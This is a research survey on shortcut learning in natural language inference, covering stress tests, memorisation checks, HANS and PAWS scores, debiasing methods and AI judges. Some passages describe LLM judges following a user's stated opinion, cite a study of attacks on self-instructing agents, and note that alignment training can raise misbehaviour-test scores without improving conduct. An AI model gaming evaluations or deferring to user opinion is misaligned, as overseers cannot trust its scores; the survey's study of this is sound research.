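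### What each test can still measure

An in-distribution test is defined relative to a training set. If researchers fine-tune an LLM on one dataset, as Zhang and Pavlick did with Llama-2-7B and MNLI, they can still use held-out pairs from that dataset as the test. A prompted model has no such dataset, so its MNLI score depends both on its ability at natural language inference and on how well its answers happen to fit MNLI's labelling habits.

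Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, prompted eight LLMs and compared them with fine-tuned models. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on MNLI, below the 87.8% of a small RoBERTa fine-tuned on it. On newly written pairs checked by human volunteers, GPT-4o scored 95% to 98%. RoBERTa had 392,702 examples to learn how MNLI's annotators separate neutral from contradiction, while GPT-4o had one instruction. The new pairs are also easier, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

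Stress tests keep their meaning best, because they compare a model's answers on the same pairs before and after a change. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns, removed all verbs, shuffled the words, or deleted the premise. To compare models with different starting scores, they computed the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps,

R = 100 · (s_changed − c) / (s_clean − c),

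where s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. RoBERTa keeps 72% on MNLI without nouns, so its accuracy falls from 87.8% to about 73%.

LLMs need one more correction, because many of them shift towards a single answer when the input is damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of the intact ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each answer's average score over the whole test before picking the highest-scoring one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R then rose from 22% to 49%, so about a third of its apparent loss came from the shift towards one answer. On a test with unequal classes, such as PAWS, this correction could also remove a justified preference for the more common label.

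Challenge sets and transfer tests work only if the model has not trained on them. HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, and developers who fine-tune on many public tasks may well include the training pairs that come with PAWS. Zhang and Pavlick kept HANS out of their fine-tuning, but they could not control what was in Llama-2's pretraining data.

| Test | With a model fine-tuned on one dataset | With a large language model |
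|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Held-out pairs from the training source | Held-out pairs from the fine-tuning data, if there are any; otherwise new pairs written to the same instructions |
| Stress | Accuracy on altered pairs | Share of above-chance accuracy kept, corrected for a shift towards one answer |
| OOD challenge set | HANS or PAWS | New pairs of the same kind, written after the model's training data were collected |
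| Transfer | Another dataset of the same task | A dataset outside every training collection, ideally newer than the model |

### Memory or shortcuts

An LLM that labels MNLI pairs correctly after their nouns are removed may have memorized the pairs. It may also be using clues that remain, such as "never" in the hypothesis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the predictions of both explanations. If the model memorized the pairs, its accuracy should fall less on pairs that occur in the training data. If it uses shortcuts, its accuracy should fall less on pairs whose label a hypothesis-only classifier can guess, and this advantage should disappear when the words that carry the clues are removed.

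They first looked for traces of the benchmarks in the models. Qwen3.8-27B could fill in a hidden word in 23% to 35% of the items, and did about as well on MNLI as on ANLI, an inference dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which leaves fewer surface clues. They then searched OLMo 2's public training data for exact 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found matches for 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia, so these matches probably reflect the source text rather than the benchmark itself. They found matches for 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses, which exist only in the benchmarks.

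Performance held up no better on pairs whose premise was in the training data than on other pairs. In 7 of 80 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about 4, and the differences went in both directions. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because a model that has read a premise may not have seen the full pair and its label. The most important comparison would use items whose hypothesis was in the training data, but each task had only 10 to 18 of these, which is too few.

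The evidence for shortcuts is stronger. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right (the easy pairs) than on the others (the hard pairs) when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "no" and "never", the model lost more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo 3 behaved the same way. The four models that they accessed through a provider did not show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were removed.

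Reliance on the hypothesis has still shrunk. On intact MNLI pairs, OLMo 3 32B labeled 93.6% of the easy part and 87.4% of the hard part correctly, a gap of about 6 points. BERT's gap on a similar split was about 14 points.

The most direct test used pairs that no model could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other LLMs write hypotheses for them. The LLMs wrote one set under MNLI's instructions to annotators and the other under instructions that rule out the best-known clues, such as a negation in a contradiction. After the human check, 168 pairs remained in the first set and 148 in the second. The table gives accuracy on intact MNLI pairs, followed by R without nouns on four sets.

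| Model | MNLI accuracy | R, MNLI | R, ANLI | R, new MNLI-style pairs | R, new pairs without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 24 | | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
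| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

All eight LLMs kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs, even though they could not have memorized them. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed in all seven models tested. Some of the differences are small, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-point difference is within sampling error for sets of this size. The eight results are also not independent, because every model answered the same pairs. A single volunteer checked most of the pairs, and the hypotheses without clues are longer.

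Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. This could mean that reasoning reduces the use of shortcuts, but the evidence comes from one model on 400 items per task. On the new pairs, Grok also showed the same preference for MNLI-style clues as the other models.

A model can also do well on damaged input by using facts it learned in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the questions contain no obvious clue, and the models probably relied on biology learned in training. Success without the premise was good evidence that BERT used a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence for an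 LLM.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for looking inside the model, since two models can behave identically through different mechanisms. It uses the NLI shortcuts as its case study. If researchers could read the mechanism directly, they would not have to guess which challenge set to build next. But the paper acknowledges that interpretability methods, like the models, can fail on data unlike the data they were developed on. In one case it cites, researchers used chat data to find an internal feature linked to refusing requests, and the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

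### Recent scores on HANS and PAWS

Scores for the strongest current models on all of HANS or PAWS are hard to find, probably because few developers still report them. *SkillPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that write reusable instructions for themselves from tasks they have solved, has the most recent figures. When not under attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two agent systems scored 94% and 92% on HANS, and 80% and 79% on PAWS.

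That HANS score is between the 76% that McCoy and colleagues reported for crowd workers and the 97% they reported for linguists. The percentages are consistent with samples of 100 HANS pairs and 210 PAWS pairs, which would make the sampling error 2 to 3 points. The agents had already drawn instructions from 15 solved tasks, so these are not scores for the plain model. If the PAWS sample has the same mix of labels as the Quora part of PAWS, always answering "not a duplicate" would get about 72%, which would make the PAWS result less impressive.

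Older or smaller models do much worse. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) lists 65.1% on HANS for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 57.1% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 without further training. The studies used different prompts and samples, so the gap between 65% and 94% is only a rough measure of progress.

Word overlap may still affect larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-72B to reason step by step on inference pairs and found that accuracy tended to be lower where premise and hypothesis shared fewer words. Those pairs also tended to have longer sentences, so overlap may not be the cause.

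### Debiasing methods and the tests they ran

LLMs now help to debias smaller models. *UNMASK* uses an LLM to suggest shortcuts, checks them statistically, and then debiases the smaller model with product of experts. This raised BERT-base's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS and lowered it from 84.6% to 83.7% on MNLI. Using the LLM's suggestions without the statistical checks gave 60.5% on HANS, the same as using a simple count of which words go with which label. The full method's 3.3-point advantage is uncertain, since its score has a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three seeds and the alternatives ran with only one seed.

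Four other recent methods have "language model" in their title or abstract, but they differ widely in what they tested.

| Method | In-distribution | Stress | OOD challenge set | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (September 2025) | Held-out reviews | Reviews selected so that topic does not predict the label | None | None |
| C2PO (December 2025) | MNLI, and in effect HANS | None | None that is unseen | Two sets on social stereotypes, none on inference |
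| Shortcut-aware training (March 2026) | None with the training mix | None | Own test, half of it against the shortcut | None |
| Counterfactual test-time augmentation (October 2026) | Same shortcut as in training | Shortcut made uninformative | Shortcut reversed | None |

*CURE* studies topics as shortcuts, such as a link between food and positive reviews. GPT-4o labelled each review's topic, and the reviews whose topics best predicted sentiment became the training set. RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews rose from 88.5% to 89.7% on held-out reviews and from 78.8% to 83.5% on reviews with balanced topics. The study calls the second test out-of-distribution, but its reviews come from the same website as the training data. The study also used Yelp business reviews, so it could easily have tested transfer by training a model on one set of reviews and testing it on the other.

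Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for shortcuts in the gradients. They compute how well each example's gradient agrees with the gradient on a validation set (A, a cosine) and what share of the gradient comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps (R). The example then gets the weight

w = exp(−3S), with S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5).

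An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has S = 0.6 and keeps 17% of its weight. When A is below 0.3, a second step changes the direction of the gradient by removing the part that lies along the validation gradient. That part is harmful if A is negative, but it would have helped if A is between 0 and 0.3.

Averaged over three synthetic tasks, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 92.5%, and accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. The gains are large, but the model has only 3.2 million parameters, far fewer than BERT. The method also relies on 500 validation examples that all follow the true rule, a quarter as many as the training examples. Cao and colleagues do not list the natural control, which is ordinary training with those 500 examples added. In their search over 80 settings, the settings that produced the headline figures gave 87.6% overall and 74.2% on examples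 that contradict the shortcut, so the result may vary a good deal between runs.

C2PO trains LLMs on pairs of written arguments. For each question, GPT-4o writes a sound line of reasoning and then a version that reaches a wrong answer through a named shortcut, such as word overlap. Training pushes up the margin Δ between the model's scores for the two, using

L = −0.7 · log σ(Δ) + 0.3 · max(0, 1 − Δ)²,

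where σ is the logistic function. The first term is the usual one for learning from preferences. Feng and colleagues add the second because they expect the first to fade once the model prefers the sound version. With their settings, however, Δ is only a tenth of the difference in average log-probability per word piece. A large difference of 3 gives Δ = 0.3, at which the first term still pushes with 85% of its strength at zero. Fading is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the gains.

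The training data more likely explain the high HANS scores. The 15,388 training examples draw on both MNLI and HANS, and Feng and colleagues list HANS as in-domain in one comparison. They kept the test pairs out of training, but all HANS pairs come from the same 30 templates, so training on some pairs makes the rest easy. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 99.6% on HANS with C2PO, and three other preference losses reached 96.9% to 99.0%. The MNLI score is unclear because Feng and colleagues list it as 98.1% in one comparison and 65.9% in another, although the other five scores are the same in both.

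Only StereoSet and WinoBias, which test for social stereotypes, were unseen. On WinoBias, every method stayed within 2 points of the 50% expected from guessing. On StereoSet, C2PO matched the best rival method with the 14-billion-parameter model and beat the best rival by 3 points with another model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, all eight trained versions scored between 43.1% and 50.5%, down from 60.1% before training. Models with nearly perfect scores on HANS therefore gained little or nothing on unseen data, and sometimes did worse.

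### AI judges and reward models

Developers also use LLMs to judge other models' answers, and train reward models whose scores guide the training of another model. Both judges and reward models can learn shortcuts, such as preferring the longer answer or the one that comes first. All four tests apply to them. The in-distribution test uses held-out preferences from the same raters. A stress test swaps the order of two answers or pads one with irrelevant text. An out-of-distribution challenge set would contain pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and a transfer test would use preferences from different raters on different questions.

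Feng and colleagues tested C2PO as a judge on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two collections of paired answers. Agreement was 77.8% and 82.7%, compared with 57.4% and 65.3% for GPT-4. The training examples draw on both collections, so this is again an in-distribution result. MT-Bench has only 194 test items, so its sampling error is nearly 3 points.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment. The models judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the shortcut is a final sentence giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Without changing the model, the method creates a version of the input for each possible opinion and averages the model's answers, so the user's actual opinion cannot affect the result. The method requires someone to know the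 shortcut and be able to edit it.

The mathematics resembles that of product of experts, with the same assumption that shortcut and content are independent once the label is fixed. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, its log-odds for "correct" are

logit p(x, s) = logit f*(x) + log [ P(s | correct) / P(s | incorrect) ],

where s is the opinion and f* is the best prediction from the solution alone. In training, "I think this solution is incorrect" accompanied 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The last term is then log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. For either of the other two opinions it is +2.94, so replacing the opinion can multiply the odds of "correct" by 361 without any change to the solution.

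The table shows the area under the ROC curve for telling correct solutions from wrong ones, averaged over six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Test set | Fine-tuned: ordinary | Fine-tuned: averaged over edits | Not fine-tuned: ordinary | Not fine-tuned: averaged over edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion as in training | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.948 | 0.609 |
| Opinion uninformative | 0.563 | 0.725 | 0.549 | 0.609 |
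| Opinion reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.113 | 0.609 |

All three test sets contain the same 2,600 solutions, so the averaged scores do not change. The drop from 0.961 to 0.725 comes almost entirely from losing the advantage that the opinion provided. The debiased model has not lost ability, because it does better than the ordinary model when the opinion carries no information. Few experiments with BERT could separate lost advantage from lost ability so clearly, because nobody could edit a shortcut like word overlap without also changing what the sentences mean.

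The models followed the user's opinion even without fine-tuning on data that rewarded doing so. Matton and colleagues set their method's thresholds before running any tests, which avoids the tuning problem of the challenge sets. They did not test the judges on a second collection of problems, so it is unknown how well the method works when more than the opinion changes.

### The parallel in alignment training

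Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, faces a similar problem. Training on examples that resemble a test of misbehaviour can improve the score on that test without improving behaviour in other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

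Training generalised better when it looked less like the test. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

The first result matches McCoy and colleagues' finding that adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI fixed BERT's failures on HANS but not on a kind of sentence they had withheld. The second resembles the inference experiments, in which more varied training data worked better than a loss aimed at several shortcuts. The comparison is limited because NLI researchers can name the shortcut and build pairs on which it fails, whereas people auditing a model's conduct have no list of shortcuts to test, and a model can pass the audit for reasons that nobody has identified.

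Generalization is still a problem for large language models. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
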